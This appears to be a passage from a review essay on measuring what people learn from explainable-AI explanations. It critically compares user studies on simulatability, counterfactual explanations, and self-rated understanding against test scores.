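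Parts of this are plausible. In every group with an AI, people switched to its action more often than they kept a different choice or agreed with it from the start. Following the AI was also a sensible way to avoid damage, since people who more often kept their own choice caused more anomalies (r = 0.58 with the computer and 0.59 with the robot). Someone who avoids damage doesn't see its effects, such as what happens when the water runs out.

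But the self-taught group's anomalies are poor evidence that its members had a different attitude. Someone who takes more actions will cause more anomalies even if each action is just as cautious, and Matarese and colleagues compare the groups by the number of anomalies, not the number per action. They also don't report whether people who followed the AI more often did worse on the test, which would be the most direct check on over-reliance.

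A simpler explanation is that the self-taught participants had more practice. They had taken more actions and seen more effects, and the scenario questions were probably about the effects of actions. If so, the AI may have done harm mainly by using up time. Matarese and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change if everyone had a fixed number of steps instead of 30 minutes. That experiment would be worth doing because it could separate the effect of waiting for advice from the effect of relying on it.

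The groups differed in other ways too. Matarese added the self-taught group after finding no difference between the two kinds of explanation, so participants were not randomly assigned to work alone. The computer groups were in Germany, so the robot groups are the fairer comparison, and only one of those did significantly worse than the self-taught group. The German participants knew slightly more about nuclear power, which can't explain their lower scores unless it misled them, but differences in recruitment or in the laboratories might.

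Even if the AI did reduce learning, the explanations may not have been responsible. Every participant with an AI could ask both what it would do and why. No group received advice without reasons, so nobody can tell whether the explanations reduced learning further, had no effect or partly offset the harm done by the advice. The experiment is therefore not evidence against AI tutors explaining their advice, though the title *Let people fail!* is a reasonable slogan for their designers.

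### Knowing the plant and knowing the AI

Neither the paper nor the thesis gives an IP value for any group. Matarese writes in the thesis that he averaged the participants' IP values to compare the two kinds of explanation, but the results are statistical tests and plots of correct answers. *How informative is your XAI?* presents the plant as a worked example with code and contains no results from participants. In the simple version of the score that Matarese used, IP is the same as the share of correct answers, so the plots in effect show IP. The scenario questions would make up nearly half of the score, since they are 13 of the 28 questions that the thesis lists.

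As in the greenhouse example, such a score would mostly measure knowledge of the plant, not of the AI. The question "What happens to the temperature if you lower the safety rods?" has the same answer whichever AI gives the advice, and even without an AI.

The self-taught group's results show how serious this problem is. These people received no information about the AI, so a measure of that information should give them a score of zero, yet they did better on the test than three of the four groups that had questioned the AI for half an hour. This result would be a problem even if the scenario questions were about the causes of actions, because people who had never interacted with the AI would still have answered them best.

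The lack of a difference between classical and contrastive explanations is also less informative than it looks. A contrastive explanation tells people where the AI's choice departs from their own, so it might mainly help them predict what the AI will choose. The multiple-choice questions listed in the thesis did not test such predictions. The open question about how the AI worked could have shown a difference, but neither text reports the answers.

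The plant would suit a better test because the researchers have the whole tree and can look up the answer to any question about it. They could show participants eight readings, ask what the AI would recommend, then change one reading and ask again. Self-taught participants should take this test too, because anyone who understands the plant can guess that a sensible adviser would recommend adding water when little is left.

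Participants chose an action before asking for advice, so the researchers know how often those choices matched the AI's. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, iCub advised 22 people on the game Connect Four. Matarese used the share of matching moves as a direct measure of learning. This share rose from one phase to the next, but everyone went through the phases in the same order, so practice could be the reason. In the plant experiment, people with more matches had fewer anomalies per step when they worked alone (r = −0.47 with the computer and −0.49 with the robot). A match is only indirect evidence of knowing the AI, because participants chose what seemed best to them rather than predicting the AI's choice.

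### Later work

The plant's code is public, and other researchers can replace the decision tree with their own model. The Italian Institute of Technology's *Marco Matarese* page, which lists his publications up to 2025, shows no later study that names the plant. His 2025 work is about how robots influence ethical decisions.

The plant experiment could not test the effect of bad advice because its AI was an expert, but a related experiment did. In *Charm or Harm?*, Bruzzo, Matarese and colleagues (2024) had iCub give correct or incorrect suggestions to people solving two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and the Fifteen Puzzle. When the robot behaved sociably, people performed best with correct suggestions and worst with incorrect ones. When it did not, incorrect suggestions made no difference to their performance. This fits the idea that a friendly robot can lead people to follow advice they should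 question. But Bruzzo and colleagues measured the number of moves and the time people needed, so the result shows how advice influenced people, not how much they learned from an explanation.

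## Experiments that test what people learn from explanations

The test in the power plant experiment was mostly about the plant. Other researchers have tested people on the model itself by asking them to describe how it works, predict its output for a new case, or say how its output would change if a case were different. For the bank's model, the questions could be "how does it decide?", "what will it decide about Ben?" and "would it have approved Ana if her income had been high?"

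A model is simulatable if people can predict its outputs. An explanation's simulatability gain is people's prediction accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it, so the gain is negative if the explanation misleads them.

### Describing how a music recommender works

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied 17 people without a background in computer science as they listened to songs recommended by a program. The program picked artists that listeners with similar taste liked, then 100 decision trees voted on which of those artists' songs the person would enjoy. Participants had explanations on paper. One sheet gave reasons for the current song, one gave reasons for the artist, and one listed all the facts about songs that the program could use. Some participants also got a flow chart of the whole process. After each song, a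 researcher asked why the program had recommended it.

Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations' soundness (how truthfully they described the program) and completeness (how much of the program they covered). The soundest song sheets showed some of the program's actual decision trees, while the least sound showed a tree with a single question that only imitated the program's choices. The most complete sets included the flow chart. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements about the program minus incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

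The group whose explanations were both very sound and very complete had three of the four best scores, and only its members correctly described how the program chose songs. People with very complete explanations named an average of 5.5 song features that the program used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and made fewer mistakes about features (4.6 compared with 6.3). Explanations that were sound but not complete led to some of the worst scores. But each group had only four or five people, and there was no control group, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

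People consulted the song sheet for almost every song, but they talked mainly about features and rarely about the process. Some gave a single feature, such as loudness, as the whole reason for a recommendation. Few people used the flow chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The song sheet may have been popular partly because it was the only one that changed during the session.

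Everyone also assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had the full list of inputs. One person had read the list several times and still asked whether the program used lyrics.

### Predicting a model that people can see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that adds up weighted features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's predicted prices. For all typical apartments, both versions gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

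The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a control group with no model. After ten practice apartments, everyone else guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones. On the ten typical apartments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model made smaller errors than the other groups (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made larger errors than the others (t = 7.96, p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the eight-feature comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices gave the same result.

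Both groups that saw the weights had the whole rule, which is all the general information about such a model. They could use it when there were two features, but with eight they did worse than people who had only watched the model at work. This shows the difference between information and information that human readers can use. People could look at the weights while they answered, so their difficulty was with the arithmetic or with knowing where to look, not with remembering the weights.

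The last two apartments tested whether people could see when the model was wrong. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and does not account for how unusual this combination is, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The two-feature group could predict the model, but this did not help them see when it was wrong.

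Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, some participants read a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. This supports their explanation, and it means that a designer can reduce the harm without hiding the weights.

### New cases and altered cases

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five explanation methods on two kinds of question. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, and predict the model's output for a changed version of that input.

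Four of the methods explain a single output in different ways:

- LIME gives feature weights.
- Anchor gives a condition under which the model will very probably produce the same output.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
- Prototype shows a similar known case and the features that make it similar.

The fifth, Composite, combines the other four. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive or negative, and others predicted whether it would classify a person's income as above $50,000.

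For forward simulation, participants first studied 16 examples of the model's outputs without explanations and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The test never included the explained examples, because many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for instance, shows the probability that the model assigns to its output. For counterfactual simulation, participants predicted the model's output for each altered input twice, the second time with an explanation of the output for the original input.

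The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns divide the answers by kind of question, and the last two by subject. Bold marks significant results.

| Method | New cases | Altered cases | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 69.7% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | **+11.3** |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
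| Decision Boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | **+9.5** | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Each change is uncertain by about 8 to 13 points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. The two significant results are not very secure either, because the table contains twenty comparisons, and about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Prototype is a model with built-in explanations rather than a tool for explaining another model, so its participants were predicting a different model from everyone else.

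Practice probably made little difference in the forward test, because four of the five methods changed accuracy on new cases by less than three points. It could still explain part of any gain, since people studied the examples twice and no group studied them twice without explanations.

One film review shows how an explanation can fail. It called a film bittersweet and "rich with human events", and the model classified the review as positive. The altered version called the film teary and the events "devoid", and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's explanation of the first output was the word "bittersweet". That word may have been enough for a positive result, but the explanation didn't apply to the altered review, which didn't contain it. LIME gave the changed words weights too small to suggest that changing them would matter. With explanations, only 7 of 13 answers to this item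 were right. Ana's stated reason has the same limit, because she can't tell from it what would happen if she found a guarantor.

### What counterfactual sentences teach about other cases

A review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations found that only 21% included any test with users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite this figure as a reason for their own 127-participant experiment. They invented an app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the units drunk, the time spent drinking, body weight, sex, and whether the person has a full stomach.

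Participants judged 40 people and saw the app's result after each answer. A control group read only that result, such as "John is over the limit". A second group read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A third group read how the result could have been different, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Everyone then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

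Over both halves, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant (p = 0.003). This difference was about as large in the second half as in the first, so it did not depend on reading explanations between answers. Still, 4.6 points is a small gain from 40 explanations, in a task where guessing "over" or "under" at random would be right half the time.

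The experiment can't show whether the counterfactual helped because of its form or because it gave more information. Both explanations name the same fact, but only the counterfactual adds a value that would reverse the result. A causal sentence with about the same information would be "John is over the limit because he drank more than 3 units". If people learned as much from that sentence as from the counterfactual, the extra information would explain the advantage.

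*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) suggests that the amount of information in an explanation affects how well people understand a model. Its experiment compared four groups who saw a model's predictions. One group got no explanation, and the others got feature importance scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. For a loan, a point counterfactual might say that an income of £45,000 would be enough for approval, while an interval counterfactual would give a range of incomes. Only the interval group understood the model significantly better than the group without explanations.

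This partly contradicts Warren and colleagues, whose counterfactuals gave single values and still helped. But their participants read 40 counterfactuals about the same five facts, so they could work out a range from the single values. It also doesn't follow that intervals are better than single values, because one result can be significant while a similar one narrowly misses significance.

### Whether learning carries over to other kinds of question

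Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested four kinds of explanation with more than 200 participants: why a system did something, why it did not do something else, how to get a certain result, and what it would do if its inputs changed. According to Warren and colleagues, all four improved people's performance on prediction and diagnosis tasks compared with no explanation, and the what-if explanations were not appreciably better than the rest. This suggests that designers may not need to provide a different kind of explanation for every kind of question users might have.

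In the alcohol experiment, learning also carried over from one kind of question to another. The explanations described one change to one person, and the counterfactual group's gain was on questions about the results for other people. But an explanation does not always help even with its own kind of question. Decision Boundary shows people which edits would change an output, yet it gave the smallest gain on altered cases of Hase and Bansal's five methods.

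Warren and colleagues report that in van der Waa and colleagues' study of advice about insulin, contrastive rules helped people identify the fact that had determined the system's advice, but did not help them predict what it would advise next. This is the clearest example of people gaining particular information without gaining general information.

People can also be slow and make mistakes when they derive specific answers from general information. In the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants could see the system's rules, which were in principle enough to answer any question about it. They were still slower and less accurate at working out whether a change would alter a recommendation than at predicting a recommendation.

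Prototype seems to have a more specific effect, since it raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points and lowered it on new cases by 2.6. But if the two results are treated as independent, the probability of a gap that size arising by chance is about 0.06. People also had the explanation beside them when they predicted altered cases, while for new cases they had to remember what they had learned from earlier examples. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype's explanations may help only when people see them next to the input. A researcher could test this by keeping the explanations in view for both kinds of question, or for neither.

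In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 199 participants a quiz with several kinds of question. The participants studied a model that sorts graduate school applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some could see a chart of how much each attribute contributed to a decision, some could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, and some could do both. The rest only browsed 20 applicants with their results.

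The quiz asked people to predict decisions, predict the effects of changes, and answer questions about unnamed attributes. Leaving out the names kept people from using general ideas about university admissions to guess how much "attribute A" counts. Both the chart and the ability to change attributes improved scores. Changing attributes helped more but took more time. People who could change attributes were in effect making their own counterfactual explanations, as many as they wanted and about whatever puzzled them, so their higher scores could reflect the kind of information, the amount of it, or the extra time.

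Prior knowledge also affects how much people learn from explanations. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting which trees grow in an area. It tested whether each explanation improved people's understanding of the model, awareness of its uncertainty, and judgement of when to trust it. Many of the explanations improved none of these on the forest task, which people knew little about. Explanations of how much each feature contributed did better on the task about defendants. People may need some idea of why a feature could matter before they can learn much from seeing its contribution.

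Explanations of one kind can improve answers to questions of another kind, but the gains are often small and not guaranteed. Nobody has yet run the experiment needed for a firm answer, which would match the explanations for length and information and test each kind on every kind of question.

### When one decision reveals the whole model

Methods that convey a lot about one decision often convey little about the model, as the insulin study shows, but this depends on the model as well as the method. Cheng and colleagues' admissions model adds up weighted attributes, so an extra point on a test counts the same for every applicant. Someone who studies the charts for a few applicants therefore learns most of the rule.

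In the bank's model, however, a higher income helps some applicants and hurts others. The more confidently Ana generalises from her own case, the more mistakes she will make about other people.

The cases also have to share the same features. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on income records but by only 1.0 on film reviews, probably because every income record has the same few entries, such as education and occupation, so people see each one many times. Reviews use different words, and knowing the weight of "funny" in one review doesn't help with another that doesn't contain the word.

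This may also explain a disagreement about whether people need an explanation of the whole model as well as of single decisions. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), adding an explanation of the whole model helped users in some studies and only increased their workload in others. The studies where it helped included tasks with tables of data, such as predicting the risk that someone will reoffend, where users can't tell from one defendant's record whether the model gives age too much weight. The studies where it only added work involved texts, where users could check an explanation by reading the text, for example to see whether a review is enthusiastic.

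Some explanations help people make one decision but are not meant to teach anything more general. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested whether 98 people could tell when a model had misread a handwritten digit. The digits were in Kannada, an Indian script, so that participants could not simply read them. With each prediction, people saw three examples of the digit the model had predicted. One group saw the examples most similar to the image being classified, and the other saw more typical ones.

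On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw typical examples rated the model's mistakes as less correct on average than the other group did (2.49 against 2.83). Both groups rated its correct predictions about the same (4.33 and 4.35). The typical examples made it easier to spot images that did not belong with them. Someone can do this well without knowing which digits the model tends to confuse. People judged only whether each output was right, so the test did not measure whether they could predict what the model would do with another image.

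### Explanations given in conversation

Readers confused by a fixed explanation can't ask questions about it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, built a chatbot that answers questions about explanations of image classifiers. Their 60 participants were not AI experts. One third talked to this chatbot and one third to LLaVA-1.5, the general model it was based on. A control group spent 15 minutes reading the explanations without a chatbot.

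Before and after the session, participants saw explanations from three classifiers for the same five images and chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on other images. The classifiers' accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%, but all three gave the same outputs for these five images, so participants could compare them only by their explanations. Someone who guessed would be right a third of the time.

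The change in accuracy from before to after differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007), and the group with the new chatbot reached the highest accuracy. With LIME explanations, for example, the control group went from 36% to 32% and the LLaVA-1.5 group from 36% to 44%. Each combination of group and explanation method had only about five people, so those figures are weak evidence by themselves, but the overall result is more convincing. LLaVA-1.5 is far weaker than current chatbots, which might help people more.

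People learned how to read the explanations. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, with highlights on several distinctive parts of an object, so someone who had learned to look for those highlights would choose correctly. As the researchers acknowledge, explanations don't always reflect how a classifier works or help people choose between classifiers. A person who applied the same rule to other images might confidently pick the wrong classifier.

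*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes a test that matches the three kinds of information more closely. Participants use a dashboard with charts of how each feature affects a model's predictions of bicycle rentals. Some get fixed guidance on how to read the charts, and others can ask for help in a conversation. They then make predictions for new cases and answer eight questions about how the model works and eight about recognising its errors. Both groups see the same charts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the form of help. The separate scores can show whether people learned about the model or only got better at estimating rentals.

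### Predicting the right answer instead of the model's answer

Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to predict the classifiers' outputs, because people can recognise the objects themselves. Someone who sees a dog will predict the output "dog", and with a good classifier this prediction will usually be right even if the person knows nothing about how the classifier works.

Hase and Bansal's film review model was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would predict about 81% of its outputs. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces this participant's score to 50%. They also made sure that half of the altered inputs changed the model's output, so that people could not do well by always answering "no change".

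Balanced tests have a drawback, because a model that is wrong half the time is unlike the one people will actually use. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy on the model's mistakes from 30% to 50%, and they predict 90% of its correct outputs with or without it. In a balanced test, their overall accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. In ordinary use, with a model that is right 80% of the time, it rises from 78% to 82%. A researcher who reports only the balanced result will make the explanation seem more useful in practice than it is.

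Warren and colleagues' experiment treated the app's formula as the truth, so the app was never wrong. Knowing the app's answer was therefore the same as knowing whether a person was over the limit. A leaflet about alcohol that didn't mention the app might have raised people's scores just as much. The self-taught group in the power plant experiment did well on a test about the plant for a similar reason.

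A better method is to ask people for both a guess at the model's prediction and their own estimate of the price. Participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Asking for people's own estimates first would be safer, because the model's price couldn't influence them. The most informative cases are those where a person expects the model to disagree with them, because knowledge of apartments alone can't easily explain a correct prediction there.

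Even with a good question, an experiment can't isolate the effect of an explanation if the groups also differ in other ways. In an experiment in *CausalXRL* (2026), people predict what an AI will do in a strategy game. One group can see SHAP values and go back to earlier moments of the game. The other can see diagrams of causes and effects but can't go back. If the second group predicts better, the benefit of the diagrams must have outweighed any disadvantage of not going back. If it predicts worse, the reason could be either the diagrams or not being able to go back.

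## What people say they understand, compared with what they can show

A good test of what people have learned about a model is slow to prepare, because the researcher must first find out what the model does in every case on the test. Asking people whether they understood takes only a minute. Researchers usually give them statements such as "I understand how the system works" and ask them to rate their agreement from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model explained XAI charts to people, and their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. That increase alone doesn't show whether they understood the charts better or only felt that they did.

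### What the rating scales ask

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists all seven items of Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale and defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) proposed the System Causability Scale, which has ten items and copies the format of a popular usability questionnaire. The table gives some items from each scale and the kind of information they concern.

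| Scale | Item | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "From the explanation, I know how the [software] works" | General |
| Satisfaction | The explanation shows me how accurate the software is | General, but about how often it is right, not how it decides |
| Satisfaction | The explanation has sufficient detail | None |
| Satisfaction | The explanation is useful to my goals | None |
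| Causability | "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" | Particular or general, depending on how people read it |
| Causability | "I could change the level of detail on demand" | None |
| Causability | I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner | None |

Neither scale has an item about what the system would do if the input were different. This is odd for the satisfaction scale, because *Measures for explainable AI* also lists questions that lead people to want an explanation, including "How does it work?", "What did it just do?" and "What would it have done if x were different?" These are close to the three kinds. Ana could truthfully agree that the guarantor sentence was detailed enough and useful to her goals, and a researcher would still not know what she had learned about the model.

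The scores are also hard to interpret. To get a causability score, the researcher adds up the ten ratings and divides by 50. A doctor in Ottawa gave a tool for predicting heart disease 43 points, or 0.86. But someone who strongly disagreed with every item would still give 0.2, and someone with no opinion would give 0.6. All ten items are worded so that agreement counts in the explanation's favour, which inflates the score if people tend to agree with whatever they read. The usability questionnaire avoids this by alternating positive and negative statements.

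### Confidence before and after the results

People tend to think they understand how things such as tides and rainbows work until they have to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model.

The model used seven facts about borrowers to predict their risk of missing a payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a kind of spreadsheet, with each fact coloured by its SHAP value. The colours explained single decisions, but participants rated their understanding of the whole model. A rating of 1 meant knowing which facts the model could use, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing exactly how much each value counted and how the facts interacted.

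Forty people took part in a video call with a researcher, and 107 others worked online alone. The table gives their average ratings at each stage.

| Stage | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (no such stage) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
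| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Seeing the results made people less confident, but answering the questions did not. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only when a researcher was present, perhaps because those participants spent longer on it (10.9 minutes against 6.7). The two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The people who worked alone ended up less confident than before they saw any explanation.

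Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overrated their understanding. The participants clearly expected to do better, but the test may have required more understanding than they had claimed on the rating scale. Someone who chose 4 claimed to know only which facts matter most, while six of the eight test questions asked for the predicted risk to within 20 percentage points. Everyone who took the test had also seen explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations taught.

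### Ratings and tests for a refused loan

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. Of four groups of 100, one got no explanation, one got the complete points system of a simple model, one got Shapley values for a neural network's decision, and one got counterfactuals giving the loan amount and the loan length that would have changed that decision. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on the subject of each statement. Bold marks significant differences from the group without an explanation.

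| Subject | Measure | None | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Rating | 4.06 | **4.90** | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| | Test (out of 2) | 1.06 | **1.36** | **1.52** | 1.16 |
| Changing the result | Rating | 3.97 | **4.84** | **4.46** | **4.86** |
| | Test (out of 2) | 0.49 | **1.36** | 0.55 | **1.05** |
| Predicting other cases | Rating | 3.93 | **5.02** | **4.31** | **4.36** |
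| | Test (out of 2) | 0.78 | **1.22** | 0.80 | **0.56** |

People who saw Shapley values felt better able to change the result, but they did about as well on the test as people who saw no explanation. The group with the points system did better, so there was plenty of room to improve. Counterfactuals made people more confident about predicting other cases and worse at it. That last result needs to be replicated, since it comes from only two questions and has a p-value of 0.02 in a table with 18 comparisons.

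The ratings and tests also don't quite match. The statement "You understand the loan algorithm" is about general knowledge, but its test asked for particular information: whether certain facts had counted for or against the participant. The questions about other cases were actually counterfactual, such as what would happen if the participant had life insurance. Still, of these studies, this one comes closest to pairing a rating with a test for each of the three kinds of information.

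### Explanations with nothing in them

A useful measure should give an empty explanation a low score. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tried this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Online workers practised two tactics, and a program recommended a better move when they made a mistake. One group got no explanations. Another got empty, or "placebic", ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved puzzles without help, and scored more for using fewer moves and less time.

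The average test scores were 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with placebic ones. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant (p = 0.024). Participants also rated the practice section, the program and the explanatory power of what it told them. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The test result is fragile because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which left 70 people.

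The second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) is stronger. Its 189 participants, in three groups of 63, chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their Social Security pensions. A placebic explanation might state that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable version added that the person would live long and so should file later to get higher monthly payments.

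On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 for the group without explanations (p = 0.073). The second difference narrowly missed significance, although the actionable group did earn significantly more bonus money for accurate answers. Satisfaction with the program was statistically equivalent in the two groups with explanations, so any difference was probably smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale.

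Ratings of explanatory power leaned towards the actionable explanations, but the study established neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence. A larger experiment might find that people can tell the two kinds of explanation apart when asked what helped them rather than what they enjoyed.

Shymanski and colleagues had also expected placebic (empty) explanations to please people more than no explanation. They did not find this in either experiment, although empty explanations did raise trust in Eiband and colleagues' small study of the meal app. The effect may depend on whether people are choosing a meal or trying to learn something for a test.

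In the pension task, people who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice section (r = −0.39) and to the explanations (r = −0.32). But participants may have judged the explanations by their own results, because the program showed them their error after each test answer and they gave their ratings at the end. The correlations therefore don't establish that ratings are even a rough test of understanding. The chess and pension tests also measured knowledge of those subjects, not of an AI, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

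### When ratings and accuracy part company

People may judge their understanding well when an explanation is correct and badly when it is not. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people curves with a highlighted stretch that supposedly showed the part an AI had used. In four groups, the highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. These groups correctly predicted 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% of the AI's outputs, respectively, while guessing would get 50% right.

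Participants also rated five items adapted from the satisfaction scale, which Baer and colleagues note has not been psychometrically validated. The ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. If this holds elsewhere, ratings don't track accuracy when explanations are flawed, which is when researchers most need a warning. But in the two groups with the worst highlights, almost everyone was close to guessing, so the lack of correlation may only reflect how little their accuracy varied.

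A better questionnaire might help. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed and validated six items about whether people feel able to predict a system, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." That feeling is the subjective counterpart of simulatability. In one experiment, 200 people studied 20 outputs of a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative, predicted its outputs for new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaire.

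Heat maps produced higher ratings than bar charts with the same information, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Adding randomness to the program made people's predictions worse without lowering their ratings. The simple correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.05. In a statistical model that included trust and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the system did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. So a rating of predictability may contain some information about what people know, but far too little to replace a test.

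### Answers that the explanation did not contain

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) suggest a reason for such overconfidence. They interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that decides credit card limits. People generally found the answer to a question when the explanation contained it, but when it didn't, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For instance, some looked at a curve showing how the prediction changes with one fact and took its shape as evidence of how important that fact was.

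This makes the satisfaction item about whether an explanation "seems complete" especially doubtful, because people may have filled the gaps themselves. An earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), found that people rated explanations easiest when they understood the stated information well but did badly on what was unstated.

In the interviews, giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people why an explanation can't answer their question, then gives them one that can. In an experiment with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. The bank could do something similar for Ana by adding "this applies to you and may not apply to other applicants" to the sentence about the guarantor, which might have spared Ben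 a useless search.

### Information that people say they would use

Ratings can at least show what people want, but interviews show it in more detail. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. From the interviews, Mansi and colleagues catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions that people would take with it.

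Only three of the categories correspond to information power:

- **User variables** connect the facts of a case to the output, which is mostly particular information.
- **Alternative outcomes** are about what the model would do with other inputs, which is counterfactual information.
- **Model specification** covers how the model works and how accurate it is, which is general information.

The other nine include where the data came from, who built the system and with what qualifications, what other users did with its advice, how to get help, and what could happen to patients or students. People mentioned the cross-references category most. It covers outside sources, such as medical guidelines or teaching standards, that they could check the output against. Someone checking whether a dose is safe may care more about the guideline than about the model.

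Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mental actions, such as recognising options or comparing the output with other knowledge, against 270 actions in the outside world and 200 within the system. When asked what information about the model's variables would lead to, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

The catalogue is a good source of ideas for designers, but it doesn't show which categories matter most. Fourteen people described what they would do in an imagined situation, using a mock-up that already had a search bar for research papers and standards. The search bar alone could have made cross-references rank first.

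### What ratings can and cannot measure

The best argument for ratings is that an explanation has no effect if nobody reads it. Two of the doctors Mansi and colleagues interviewed said they got frustrated with incorrect justifications or information and decided not to use the system. A test of knowledge would miss this frustration, since people can learn from something they dislike. Schuff and colleagues make a comparison with a study of university teaching, in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. From the test results alone, a teacher would not see why students were losing motivation.

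A bank can find out whether customers find its refusal letters clear by asking them. Ratings are cheap enough to collect for dozens of drafts, and a very low rating is a good reason to rewrite a letter. But whether people return to an explanation is better evidence of use than whether they call it useful.

Ratings are a poor measure of information in nearly all of these studies, so the IP score's formula rightly excludes them.

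Researchers who measure both what people say they understand and what they can show should report the two separately, because people who wrongly think they understand a bank's model see no reason to ask for help, while those who know they don't understand it can ask. Unlike a single overall rating of understanding, scoring people's confidence in each answer can show which beliefs are the problem, provided they rate their confidence before they see any results.

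## Tests in which a language model is the reader

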